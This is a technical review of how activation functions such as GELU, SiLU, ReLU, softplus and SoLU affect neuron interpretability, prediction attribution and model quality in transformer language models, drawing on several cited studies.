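A matched neuron in one layer of Gemma 3 4B typically has two neuron features, one for each sign. For example, the activation of neuron 4858 in layer 20 varies with the token's position in a line of text, and separate transcoder features follow its positive and negative sides. This supports splitting neurons by sign, but transcoder features can't have negative activations, so a transcoder needs two of them to copy a neuron that fires strongly in both directions. The result shows that both signs contribute enough to be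 worth copying, but not that they always have different meanings.

Shabalin and Piotrowski give two further reasons to take neuron features more seriously than the rest. First, they measured the cosine between the transcoder's and the original MLP's responses to small changes in the input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for all its other features. Second, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one setup with 256,000 features, about 20,400 appeared in both runs, and 62% of these were neuron features.

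The second argument depends on the type of transcoder. With a different activation rule and training procedure, about 67,000 features recurred, but only 13,000 features were neuron features. At least four fifths of the recurring features therefore didn't match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski can't yet explain them.

All of these comparisons use sign-split neurons. They show that such neurons can compete with transcoder features, but not how much worse the same neurons would do without the split.

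### Counting contributions with their signs

A method can also take account of the sign of a neuron's effect on the prediction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin calculates how much each component directly adds to or subtracts from the score of the predicted token. A component is either an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head. Its contribution is

activation × (write vector · direction that raises the token's score)

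A neuron with a negative activation can raise a token's score if its write vector points away from that token. In gated models, Oskin found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction have negative activations, as the symmetry of gated neurons implies. Anyone who listed the tokens those components' write vectors favour, without checking the sign of the activation, would get the wrong tokens.

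Oskin asks how many components it takes to account for 90% of a prediction. The answer depends on what the 90% is a percentage of. Suppose four components contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a token's score, a thousand others contribute 0.01 each, and another thousand contribute −0.01 each.

| Total used | Size of the total | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Net sum | 10 | 3 |
| Positive contributions only | 20 | 804 |
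| Absolute values | 30 | 1,704 |

The contributions are the same in every row, but the small ones cancel in the net sum and add up in the other two totals.

The same thing happens in Oskin's GELU model, which has 46,080 components. Over 115 fairly confident predictions, the median count was 53 with the net sum, 11,974 with positive contributions and 23,971 with absolute values. The negative contributions typically totalled twenty times the net score. The percentage matters much less than the choice of total, since raising the threshold from 90% to 99% increased the net-sum count by at most a quarter in the five models where Oskin tried it.

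### Does the signed count hide opposing work?

If negative contributions total 20 times the net score, positive ones must total about 21 times. The 53 components in the signed count supply only 0.9 times the net score. The other components add about 20.1 times the net score and subtract 20, and the signed count excludes both amounts. Someone could object that this near-perfect balance is part of the computation, and that the small count leaves it out by assumption.

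Oskin's removal experiments answer part of the objection. Removing the components with the largest net contributions changed the prediction far more often than removing random components, which changed it at most 5% of the time. Choosing components by net contribution also had a more specific effect than choosing them by absolute contribution. When Oskin removed 16 components chosen by net contribution, the predicted token's score fell by 5.1 times the average change in other tokens' scores. The ratio was 2.9 for components chosen by absolute contribution, because these include components that were lowering the predicted token's score.

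Oskin also looked for neurons dedicated to suppressing a rival token. He compared pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. In each pair, he studied the token that won at one position and lost at the other. The losing token still received a positive net push in at least 95% of pairs, so it lost because the winner's push was stronger. Removing eight of the components that most suppressed the loser made it win in only 8% to 26% of pairs, depending on the model. Oskin reports that the same would happen for any other token, and concludes that there are no circuits dedicated to "not this token".

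This is good evidence against a few strong suppressors with a specific target. It's weaker evidence against the kind of suppression GELU's tail might produce, in which thousands of neurons each contribute a little, because removing eight of them would have little effect.

The components with the largest contributions are rarely enough to produce the prediction by themselves. When Oskin zeroed everything else at a position, a median of eight components was enough to give the same token, but he had to use the known answer to find them. Keeping the eight largest contributors instead gave the same token for only 7% of predictions. One reason is that the signed count includes only direct effects on the output, so it misses a neuron that matters because a later neuron uses its output.

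Oskin attributes most of the cancelling remainder to general maintenance of the residual stream. He found that a fixed linear map of a layer's input accounts for 74% of what the layer adds when measured by length, or about 55% by squared length, the usual measure of explained variance. By either measure, a large part of each layer's output doesn't depend on computation specific to the current token. But the remainder still affects predictions. When Oskin kept only the components in the signed count at a position, the predicted token's lead over its closest rival fell by a median of 10.8 logits, the units of the model's raw scores. That is much less than the 36.2 for an equally large random set, but enough to change many predictions.

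The signed count is a good way to identify which components produce a token's score, but it can't show that the thousands of components it leaves out do nothing useful.

### Small outputs and closed gates

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong activations. Even the sorting test that sampled across a neuron's range used only texts from tokens where the neuron was among the most active in its layer. A neuron with a weakly negative gate will rarely be in that group. Based on informal checks, they suspect that weak activations may be just as interpretable, but they leave this for later work.

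Their derivation of the read directions also fails when the gate is closed. The table applies the exact response formula to a strongly open gate and a slightly closed one. The activation is negative in all four rows, and the last column gives the change in the input that would make it more negative.

| Gate value | Linear value | Function in the gate | Activation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
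| 4 | −4 | SiLU | −15.7 | 4.2*g* − 3.9*u* |
| 4 | −4 | GELU | −16.0 | 4.0*g* − 4.0*u* |
| −1 | 4 | SiLU | −1.08 | −0.29*g* + 0.27*u* |
| −1 | 4 | GELU | −0.63 | 0.33*g* + 0.16*u* |

When the gate is open, the SiLU and GELU neurons both respond to roughly the difference *g* − *u*, as predicted. When it is closed, the SiLU neuron responds to almost exactly the opposite direction, and the GELU neuron to something closer to the sum. Splitting activations only by their own sign puts open-gate and closed-gate cases into the same feature. This matters little for the strongest activations but could mislead a study of weak ones. Also splitting by the sign of the gate value would avoid this.

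None of these experiments shows whether GELU or SiLU makes neurons easier to interpret. The Gemma models use GELU in the gate, and the Qwen and Llama models use SiLU. But Gemma 3 also normalises the output of each MLP, and different groups trained the transcoders with different settings. The model in which Oskin found the 53 components uses GELU without a gate, so its negative activations come only from the tail, but his count doesn't separate negative activations from positive ones.

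## Model quality when the activation function is changed

The most direct test of whether models need the negative tail is to train one without it and compare how well it predicts text. Most groups that have done this found that ReLU does almost as well as GELU or SiLU, but one recent study found that it does much worse.

### The original benchmarks

Hendrycks and Gimpel compared GELU with ReLU and ELU on small non-transformer networks. The table gives the median test errors, in percent, over three or five runs.

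| Task | GELU | ReLU | ELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.57 | 12.67 | 12.91 |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 29.3 | 29.5 | 29.6 |
| Images, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 7.89 | 8.16 | 8.41 |
| Images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.74 | 21.77 | 22.98 |

GELU had the lowest error in every comparison, but some of the margins are very small. The tweet test set has 500 tweets, so if a tweet averages 15 words, GELU got only seven or eight more words right than ReLU. On CIFAR-100, GELU's error was about one percentage point lower than ReLU's. However, the same ReLU network had an error of 22.89% before Hendrycks and Gimpel adjusted its design and training, so those adjustments reduced the error by about as much as the switch to GELU did.

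ELU came last on all four tasks even though its outputs go down to −1, which suggests that negative outputs alone don't explain GELU's advantage. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that SiLU, whose tail is deeper than GELU's, did worse than GELU but usually better than ReLU and ELU. So quality didn't simply improve with the depth of the negative side. A shallow dip could still help where a deep one doesn't, or GELU's advantage could come from its smooth bend around zero.

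### Language models trained from scratch

In *ReLU Strikes Back*, researchers at Apple trained OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They wanted to return to ReLU because its exact zeros let a computer skip some calculations. Their four activation functions all have the form *x*σ(β*x*), where a larger β makes the bend at zero sharper. The lowest outputs listed below are calculated from this formula.

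| β | Function | Lowest output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SiLU | −0.278 |
| 1.7 | Close to GELU | −0.164 |
| 8 | Between GELU and ReLU | −0.035 |
| Infinite | ReLU | 0 |

All four models performed very similarly. The paper shows this mainly with training curves, and reports that GELU or SiLU was at times slightly better. It argues that ReLU can catch up with slightly longer training.

The experiment compares four tail depths but only two kinds of function. Since *x*σ(β*x*) equals SiLU(β*x*)/β, a SiLU neuron can match a neuron with any finite β if its read vector is multiplied by β and its write vector is divided by β. The three smooth versions can therefore represent the same networks, and differ only in where training starts and how it proceeds. Only ReLU removes the tail in a way that the weights can't undo. The researchers also followed the training recipe of OPT, which originally used ReLU,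 so any bias in the settings probably favoured ReLU.

A newer paper, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026), compares ReLU with SiLU in the gated design of current models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on about 30 billion tokens, once with ReLU in the gate and once with SiLU. The ReLU model averaged 46.4% on seven reasoning and common-sense tests, and the SiLU model 47.1%.

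Cetin and colleagues' ReLU model had a final loss of 2.255, and their SiLU model had a final loss of 2.240. They describe these losses as equivalent, but the difference makes the ReLU model's perplexity about 1.5% higher. That agrees fairly well with Shazeer's much smaller gated models, in which ReLU's perplexity was about 1% higher than SiLU's.

The difference in task accuracy is harder to interpret. Two other models in the same study had nearly equal losses (2.297 and 2.298) but differed by 0.4 points in accuracy, so a gap of 0.7 points between single runs could be largely chance. Removing the gate from the ReLU model without changing the number of parameters changed its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Shazeer had measured a clear improvement in loss from gating, which suggests that these seven tests are too coarse to show small differences in quality.

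### Dead neurons and lost quality

The study by Cetin and colleagues also bears on the "dying ReLU" argument. If ReLU models lose quality because some of their neurons stop learning, reviving those neurons should improve the models.

Most models in the study were trained with a penalty on the size of their activations. With the recommended penalty, an average of 29 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer were active on a token, compared with 911 without it. More than 30% of neurons were dead, meaning they stayed inactive throughout a training step of about a million tokens.

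Cetin and colleagues then trained another model and revived its dead neurons after every step. They replaced each dead neuron's gate read vector with a mixture of 90% of its old weights and 10% random noise. This almost eliminated dead neurons, but the final loss barely changed, from 2.297 to 2.298. Average accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, which is within the variation just described.

A large share of a model's neurons can be dead without measurably increasing its loss. The penalty probably caused most of the dead neurons here, and neurons that die for other reasons might matter more. Still, the result weakens the case for GELU's tail as a remedy for dead neurons, because even an effective remedy did not lower the loss here.

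### Converting a trained model to ReLU

*ReLU Strikes Back* also describes a way to remove the tail from a model already trained with it. The researchers replaced the activation function with ReLU throughout Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and the first Llama 7B, which uses SiLU in a gate. They then trained each model on another 30 billion tokens, equal to about 3% of Llama's original training data.

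A second stage added another ReLU after each normalisation step, so that the attention blocks and MLPs no longer received negative inputs. These models got 50 billion tokens of further training. The table gives average accuracy in percent on nine tasks, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Original | ReLU in the MLP | Additional ReLUs after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 66.8 | 65.2 | 64.8 |
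| Llama 7B | 68.4 | 67.1 | 66.4 |

Replacing the activation function cost Falcon 1.6 points and Llama 1.3. The losses varied between tasks. Falcon's accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5% to 69.2%, while its score on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, hardly changed. (Llama's published scores suggest a drop of almost 15 points on one other task, HellaSwag, but the original score is inconsistent with the published average and is probably a misprint.)

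The researchers point out that part of the loss may come from the further training itself. A fair control would train the original model on the same additional tokens without changing its activation function. They came closer to this on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where they compared versions of each model that they had trained further with different functions. Llama scored 35.9% with GELU, 35.1% with SiLU and just under 35% with ReLU. Falcon scored between 26% and 28% with all three, which is too close to the 25% expected from guessing to show much about the effect of the function.

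*ReLU Strikes Back* removed the negative values of every neuron. Accuracy fell at first, but mostly recovered early in further training. This helps to interpret Kong and colleagues' clamping experiments, in which removing the negative gate values of just 2% of neurons doubled a later Llama model's perplexity. A trained model seems able to unlearn most of its dependence on negative values.

It's less clear how the models adapted. The overall distribution of pre-activations changed little during the conversion, so most neurons' inputs probably didn't move above zero. But the neurons that Kong and colleagues clamped are a small minority, and they could have changed a lot without visibly changing a histogram of the whole model. The tests also didn't measure grammar, which clamping damaged most. Running the same grammar tests on a converted model would show whether that ability also recovered.

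### A study in which ReLU did much worse

*Through the Looking Glass* reports a different result. Oskin trained models of GPT-2 small's size, about 124 million parameters, with several activation functions. Oskin trained each one for a single pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in 272,687 steps of 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 8.9 billion tokens in total. All versions had the same depth, width, number of attention heads, parameter budget, data and learning-rate schedule.

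Besides the GELU baseline, there were four other designs:

- The sigmoid version uses the logistic sigmoid, so every activation lies between 0 and 1. Oskin trained it with and without a small reward for activations near either end of that range, and found the two equivalent.
- The softplus version's activations are always positive and have no upper limit.
- The ReLU version uses ordinary ReLU.
- In the set-operator version, each neuron has two read vectors and two write vectors. It passes both pre-activations through a sigmoid, which gives two values *A* and *B*. It then multiplies one write vector by *AB* ("A and B") and the other by *A*(1 − *B*) ("A but not B").

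Each set-operator neuron needs twice as many weights as an ordinary one, so Oskin used half as many neurons. He also added a training objective that controls how early each layer's output may resemble the final prediction. He had previously been unable to train models made entirely of set-operator neurons.

Three of the eight GELU training runs, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, ended with clearly worse perplexity, between 21.6 and 39.5. Three of the eight sigmoid runs also failed, but none of the eight softplus runs or eight set-operator runs did. This isn't strong evidence that softplus is more reliable than GELU. If the two were equally prone to failure and three of their sixteen runs failed, all three would be GELU runs 10% of the time.

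The table leaves out the failed runs. Lower perplexity is better.

| Function | Can activations be negative? | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Yes | 19.00 to 19.65 | 24.8% to 27.4% |
| Sigmoid | No | 19.30 to 19.40 | 24.3% to 27.4% |
| Softplus | No | 19.28 to 19.78 | 22.4% to 26.9% |
| Set operators | No | 19.23 to 19.43 | 23.4% to 27.4% |
| ReLU | No | About 10% higher than the others | 20.8% to 21.9% |

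Sigmoid and softplus roughly match GELU. The typical GELU model scored about one point higher than both on LAMBADA, and Oskin says he can't rule out a real difference of that size. ReLU is clearly behind on both measures.

Three of the four alternatives come close to GELU without ever producing a negative activation. A function can still carry information about negative inputs when its outputs are all positive. Softplus, for example, returns a smaller positive number for a more negative input, so later layers can tell two negative inputs apart. The rest of the model can cancel the positive offset that softplus adds. A softplus neuron could therefore do what Kong and colleagues call negative differentiation.

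### The change to attention

According to Oskin's account of the design, his sigmoid, softplus, ReLU and set-operator models differ from the GELU baseline in their attention heads as well as their MLP neurons. In his caption for the list of models, however, he describes the neuron as the only difference. The baseline uses ordinary attention. In the sigmoid, softplus and ReLU models, the heads pass their value vectors, the information they copy from other positions, through a sigmoid. The set-operator model restricts these values in a similar way.

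The comparison between GELU and ReLU therefore changes both the activation function and the attention, so part of ReLU's deficit could come from the altered attention. The good results for sigmoid and softplus are also uncertain, because the altered attention could have helped or hurt them. Oskin lists no GELU model with the altered attention and no ReLU model with ordinary attention, either of which would have separated the two effects.

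The comparison between softplus and ReLU is better controlled, because the two versions differ only in their activation function. Both have the altered attention, and neither has the extra reward. The ReLU version does about 10% worse, but neither function has a negative tail, so the tail can't explain the gap.

Oskin's explanation is that ReLU destroys information by mapping all negative inputs to the same output, while sigmoid and softplus give every input a different one. But a model doesn't need every input to have a different output, since GELU maps pairs of negative inputs to the same output and still does well. Another possible explanation is that softplus has a positive gradient everywhere, so a neuron can learn from tokens that give it a negative input, whereas a ReLU neuron can't.

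The method from *The Resurrection of the ReLU* could distinguish between these explanations. It computes ordinary ReLU outputs but uses a smooth function's slope for the gradients. If a model trained this way matched softplus, the gradient would be the cause of the gap, whereas a remaining 10% gap would be better explained by lost information.

### Why the studies disagree

ReLU's deficit is far larger in Oskin's study than in the other studies that give exact losses. The percentages below are calculated from the published losses, except Oskin's, which is his own estimate.

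| Study | Type of neuron | Compared with | ReLU's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | Ungated | GELU | 0.2% lower |
| Shazeer | Gated | SiLU | 0.9% higher |
| Cetin and colleagues | Gated | SiLU | 1.5% higher |
| *Through the Looking Glass* | Ungated | All other versions | About 10% higher |

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference in results by itself. Oskin's models have less than a tenth of the parameters of the models in *ReLU Strikes Back* and the study by Cetin and colleagues, and a small model might be less able to compensate for what ReLU discards. However, Shazeer's ungated models had MLPs with the same dimensions as Oskin's, and ReLU did as well as GELU in them. The comparison is imperfect because Shazeer's models filled in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token.

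The amount of training data doesn't explain the disagreement either. Oskin's models were trained on about 72 tokens per parameter, and those in *ReLU Strikes Back* on about 77. Cetin and colleagues used about 21, and their ReLU model still came close to its SiLU counterpart. The absence of bias terms, which might make a ReLU neuron's threshold harder to adjust, is also a poor explanation, since Cetin and colleagues left them out of their MLPs too.

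The altered attention is a better candidate because none of the other studies uses it. A sigmoid returns 0.5 when its input is zero, so each head adds a sizeable constant to the residual stream at every position. Sigmoid and softplus MLPs evidently work despite this. A ReLU MLP may work less well, for example if the constant pushes many of its neurons below zero, where they get no gradient. This is speculation, but it would explain why ReLU fails in this setting and not in the others.

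Tuning could also have contributed. Oskin used the same learning rate for every function, while Hendrycks and Gimpel tried three for each function in most of their experiments. Three of eight baseline runs failed, which suggests that the settings were close to unstable even for GELU. The ReLU models trained stably, but their perplexity was 10% above the others, at around 21, which is worse than the 20.55 of a sigmoid run that Oskin excluded as a failure. The ReLU models may have settled into a poor solution that a different learning rate would have avoided.

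Given the other studies, Oskin's 10% is probably not typical of ReLU, which usually seems to raise perplexity by 0 to about 1.5%. Repeating his ReLU runs with ordinary attention and a few learning rates would test this, and would take fairly little compute because the models are small.

### Squared ReLU and trainable tails

The Nemotron models use squared ReLU, whose output and gradient are both zero for negative inputs. This is some evidence that a negative tail isn't essential for good performance. In *Training nGPT*, SwiGLU did up to 1% better than squared ReLU, but it also adds a gate and has a different shape for positive inputs, so it's impossible to say how much of the difference, if any, comes from the tail. Gating could easily account for all of it, since adding a gate while keeping ReLU lowered the loss by 1.9% in Shazeer's experiments.

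An experiment could isolate the tail's effect by comparing GELU with a function that matches it for positive inputs and returns zero for negative ones. None of the comparisons above does this. Replacing GELU with ReLU also straightens the curve above zero, and replacing it with softplus changes the output everywhere.

Another approach is to use a function with a trainable negative part, such as xIELU. A GELU model can partly adjust the shape of its negative side by making its read vectors longer or shorter, but this also changes how the neuron responds to positive inputs. With a separate parameter for the negative side, researchers could see whether training removes it, keeps it or makes it deeper. If training kept it, that would show that negative outputs were of some use, but not that the model would perform noticeably worse without them. To measure that, researchers would have to train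 the same model again with its negative side fixed at zero.

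## How readable and editable neurons are under different activation functions

Several activation functions give models of nearly equal quality, so a developer could choose among them for other reasons, such as how easily people can understand and change single neurons. Researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2022 with a function designed for the purpose. Oskin's more recent study compares GELU with several alternatives and finds that GELU neurons are harder to read from their weights but, for one kind of edit, much easier to change. The part of GELU's curve below zero contributes to both results.

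### SoLU and competition between neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to train models whose neurons each respond to one feature. They started from the approximation of GELU that multiplies *x* by a logistic sigmoid and replaced the sigmoid with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. They called the result the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

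SoLU(*x*)ᵢ = *x*ᵢ · e^*x*ᵢ / Σⱼ e^*x*ⱼ

The sum in the denominator runs over all the neurons in the layer. A neuron's activation therefore depends on the other neurons' pre-activations as well as its own, and the neurons compete. The formula gives these outputs for a layer of four neurons:

| Pre-activations | SoLU outputs |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
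| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 4, −1, 0, 0 | 3.83, −0.006, 0, 0 |

SoLU keeps nearly all of the value of a single strongly active neuron, but shrinks a feature spread evenly over four neurons to a quarter. This favours giving an important feature its own neuron during training. SoLU also has a negative tail, but competition from other neurons can almost remove it. In the last row, a pre-activation of −1 gives −0.006, compared with −0.159 under GELU.

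Three members of the team rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and from each ordinary model of the same size, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two on about 20 passages in which it fired strongly. They marked it as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. With 240 neurons in each group, chance can't explain a gap that large. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognise in two minutes.

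### Features that return after normalisation

SoLU on its own made models perform only as well as ordinary models that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by applying layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, after SoLU. The resulting models performed like ordinary models within 5% of their own size.

The repair also undoes much of the competition. The softmax denominator is the same for every neuron in the layer, so it cancels when the normalisation divides by the standard deviation:

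LN(SoLU(*x*)) = LN(*x* · e^*x*)

The normalisation after SoLU can enlarge a feature that SoLU has shrunk. Suppose one input gives four neurons the pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and another gives them (1, 1, 0, 0). The largest activations are 3.79 and 0.37 after SoLU, and 1.73 and 1 after the normalisation. Later layers receive the normalised values, but the raters looked at the activations before normalisation, where the second pattern looks negligible.

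To see whether models use this route, one member of the team sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. Among weak activations, unrelated passages were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The sorting was informal and not blind, but the difference was large. The researchers suspect that SoLU aligns some features with neurons, which makes them easy to find, but hides others in small activations, where they are harder to study than in an ordinary model.

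Part of the improvement doesn't come from the activation function, since a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues also say they have become more pessimistic about their rating method, because strong activations are weak evidence of whether a neuron has one meaning across its whole range. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found the same weakness in gated neurons with their sorting test.

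Researchers have since tried other ways to build more readable models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists methods that train models with sparse features, sparse weights or sparse attention.

### Predicting a neuron's tokens from its weights

*Through the Looking Glass* measures readability without human raters. Oskin asks whether a neuron's read vector alone can predict which tokens make the neuron most active. The test has four steps:

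1. Take the 512 most frequent tokens. Put each one in turn at a fixed position in 16 texts, and average the input that a given MLP receives at that position.
2. Take the dot product of the neuron's read vector with each token's average input, after subtracting the mean over all tokens. This gives the predicted ranking.
3. Put the same tokens into 16 other texts and average the neuron's real activation for each token. This gives the measured ranking.
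4. Compare the top *K* tokens in the two rankings.

Two random lists also overlap, and the overlap grows with *K*, so Oskin corrects for chance:

agreement = (share of tokens in common − *K*/512) / (1 − *K*/512)

A perfect prediction scores 100% and a random one scores 0% on average. He ran the test on his GELU model and on the versions that had other activation functions and altered attention.

| Function | Agreement on the top 8 tokens | Agreement on the top 256 tokens |
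|---|---|---|
| GELU | 58.9% | −9.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Softplus | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Set operators | 78.8% | 82.8% |

For a GELU neuron, the weights correctly predict nearly five of the top eight tokens, but they do worse than chance on the longer lists. The predicted and measured lists of 256 tokens share about 116 tokens for GELU, compared with 128 for two random lists and about 233 for sigmoid and softplus.

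Even a perfect prediction from the weights wouldn't score 100%, because 16 texts give only a rough estimate of a neuron's average activations. Oskin therefore compared measured rankings from separate sets of texts. For the sigmoid model, their agreement was 79.2% on the top 8 and 81.6% on the top 256, so the weights predict the measured ranking about as well as a second measurement would. For GELU, agreement was 72.4% and 69.6%, so the measured ranking is fairly stable and noise can't explain why the weights fail to predict it.

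### How GELU changes the order

The read vector predicts the order of the pre-activations, but the test compares this prediction with the order of the activations. Sigmoid and softplus are increasing functions, so they preserve the order within any one text. GELU decreases below its minimum at −0.752, so it reverses the order of pre-activations in that range. The example below uses five invented tokens and assumes that each one always gives the neuron the same pre-activation.

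| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| GELU | 0.841 | −0.154 | −0.159 | −0.046 | −0.0001 |
| Sigmoid | 0.731 | 0.378 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.018 |

The order by pre-activation is A, B, C, D, E, and the sigmoid preserves it. The order by GELU activation is A, E, D, B, C. Both orders put A first, but A is the only token their top threes share, while two random lists of three from these five tokens would share 1.8 on average. In real GELU neurons, the two orders also agree well at the top of the list but less than chance further down.

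In the actual test, each token's pre-activation also varies from text to text, so under any curved function, average activations can rank tokens differently from average pre-activations. A token with pre-activations of −4 and 2 in two texts has a lower average pre-activation than a token that always has −0.5, but its average activation is higher under sigmoid, softplus and GELU. The text with the pre-activation of 2 contributes nearly all of that average. With GELU, a higher pre-activation can also raise the output in some texts and lower it in others, so a token's average activation can rise or fall as its pre-activations rise.

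### Swapping only the function

Oskin checked this explanation on a single trained GELU model, which avoids the differences between his separately trained models. He recorded each token's pre-activations, ranked the tokens by average pre-activation, and compared this ranking with the one by average activation. He then repeated the comparison with another function in place of GELU, changing nothing else.

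With softplus and sigmoid, agreement was between 96% and 99% for the top 8, 32 and 128 tokens, so averaging over texts does little harm when the activation function always rises. With GELU, agreement was 67% for the top 8 tokens and 55% for the top 32. The results were nearly identical in three training runs.

The attention heads of the GELU model provide a second check. Each head has 64 channels, and each channel uses its own read vector to collect a value from other positions. No activation function comes between that vector and the collected value. In a version of the test with 256 candidate tokens, agreement for channels rose from 84% on the top 8 to 90% on the top 128, while agreement for neurons in the same model fell from 60% to −12%.

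The swap shows that GELU causes much of the disagreement, but it doesn't show that GELU neurons' weights contain less information. The weights can predict the pre-activations well and still rank the activations wrongly. Someone who knows that a model uses GELU could estimate each token's pre-activations, apply GELU and rank the results. This might restore much of the agreement, though it would require good estimates of how far the pre-activations lie below zero and how much they vary.

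The measure also doesn't reflect how much the activations differ. GELU outputs for negative inputs all lie within 0.17 of each other, so many of the tokens that change places on the longer lists have nearly equal activations. A token with a pre-activation of −4 ranks above one with a pre-activation of −0.5, because −0.0001 is greater than −0.154. This order is correct for activations, but a person who wants to know what a neuron detects will usually care more about the few tokens with large positive activations, which the weights of a GELU neuron predict fairly well.

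### ReLU's rank depends on the averaging

Oskin describes ReLU as the easiest function to read, but says it lowers quality. This ranking depends on how he combines the texts. He either averages a token's activations, as above, or ranks the tokens within each text and averages the ranks. The first two columns below come from the version with 256 candidate tokens, and the last column gives the range over training runs, without the correction for chance.

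| Function | Averaging activations, top 8 | Averaging activations, top 128 | Averaging ranks, top 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 60% | −12% | 34% to 38% |
| Sigmoid | 74% | 68% | 67% to 71% |
| ReLU | 51% | 14% | 76% to 80% |

ReLU ranks last of the three on the top 8 by the first method but first by the second, possibly because a ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for many tokens, so its ranking further down depends on a few texts in which a token happens to activate it. Sigmoid beats GELU by both methods, so that comparison is more reliable.

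ReLU's decline by the first method supports Oskin's conclusion that the weights can predict a long list only if the activation function keeps negative inputs distinct and in the right order. ReLU never reverses the order of two inputs, but it maps all negative inputs to zero and so loses their order.

ReLU's results were mixed on a different test. Oskin measured the share of neurons that respond to a few tokens more selectively than 95% of random directions in the same layer do. It was 64% in his ReLU model, 65% in the sigmoid model, 70% in the softplus model and 38% in the GELU model. In OPT-125M, a ReLU model that Meta trained, it was only 11%, the lowest of any model he tested, and in GPT-2 it was 22%. So ReLU alone doesn't make neurons selective. The altered attention in Oskin's own models, or another difference in training, may account for part of their high scores.

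### Badly trained models look more readable

A model that has learned less can be easier to describe, and some of the training runs that Oskin excluded for poor quality scored higher on readability than the good ones. By the rank method, the five good GELU runs scored between 34% and 38%, while the three bad ones scored 41%, 49% and 49%. The three bad sigmoid runs scored 73%, 76% and 79%, also above all the good sigmoid runs. In the worst GELU run, which had a perplexity of 39.5, a single component accounted for 90% of a typical prediction.

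To detect such cases, Oskin measured how many independent directions the early layers use. The worst GELU run used about 30, compared with 98 to 107 in the good runs. The good sigmoid runs used about as many as the good GELU runs, or slightly more, so poor training doesn't explain why sigmoid neurons are more readable than GELU neurons. It may explain part of ReLU's high score by the rank method, since his ReLU models had clearly worse perplexity. Oskin has no explanation for one bad sigmoid run, which scored higher than the good ones even though its early layers hadn't lost any independent directions.

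### Correct lists that people can't interpret

A correct list of tokens doesn't always explain a neuron. In the GELU model, only 11 of a typical neuron's top 40 tokens form a related group in the model's token embeddings, and those 11 account for 28% of the neuron's response. Many of the rest belong to grammatical classes, such as auxiliary verbs or words that open a clause, which embeddings group poorly. The sigmoid model's lists are easier to describe, but Oskin found that whole lists didn't form coherent groups in that model's embeddings either.

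Averaging over texts also removes the effect of context. Some of the SoLU neurons fired on "die" only in German, and a neuron like that might have an ordinary average for "die" over 16 English texts. The test measures how a neuron responds to single common tokens, so it suits the early layers better than the middle ones.

Sigmoid and softplus also had a much smaller advantage when Oskin described components by what their strongest inputs from earlier layers carry, rather than by their own weights. For components that mostly promote the token the model predicts, these input-based descriptions were right 4.6 times as often as random ones in the GELU model, 4.9 times in the sigmoid model and 3.7 times in the softplus model. Changing the activation function mainly affects how well a neuron's own weights predict its activations.

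### Circuit sizes

Oskin also asked whether the activation function changes how many components a prediction depends on. He measured this in four ways:

- how many components supply 90% of the net score
- how many of the largest contributors he had to remove to change the prediction
- how many components he found by tracing each contributor's inputs back through the network
- how many were enough to reproduce the prediction when he set all others at that position to zero

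The table gives medians.

| Model | 90% of net score | Removal changes the prediction | Traced back | Enough to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 53 | 13 | 736 | 8 |
| Sigmoid | 34 | 4 | 99 | 12 |
| Softplus | 36 | 5 | 123 | 10 |
| ReLU | 32 | 5 | 182 | 13 |
| GPT-2 (GELU) | 81 | 12 | 984 | 6 |
| OPT-125M (ReLU) | 31 | 6 | 700 | 16 |

GELU has the largest circuits by the first three measures and the smallest by the fourth, so whether other functions produce smaller circuits depends on how one defines a circuit. A GELU model spreads the credit for a prediction over more components and still works after more of them are removed, yet a few are enough to reproduce the answer. This would make sense if the GELU model were more redundant, with several groups of components that can each give the same answer.

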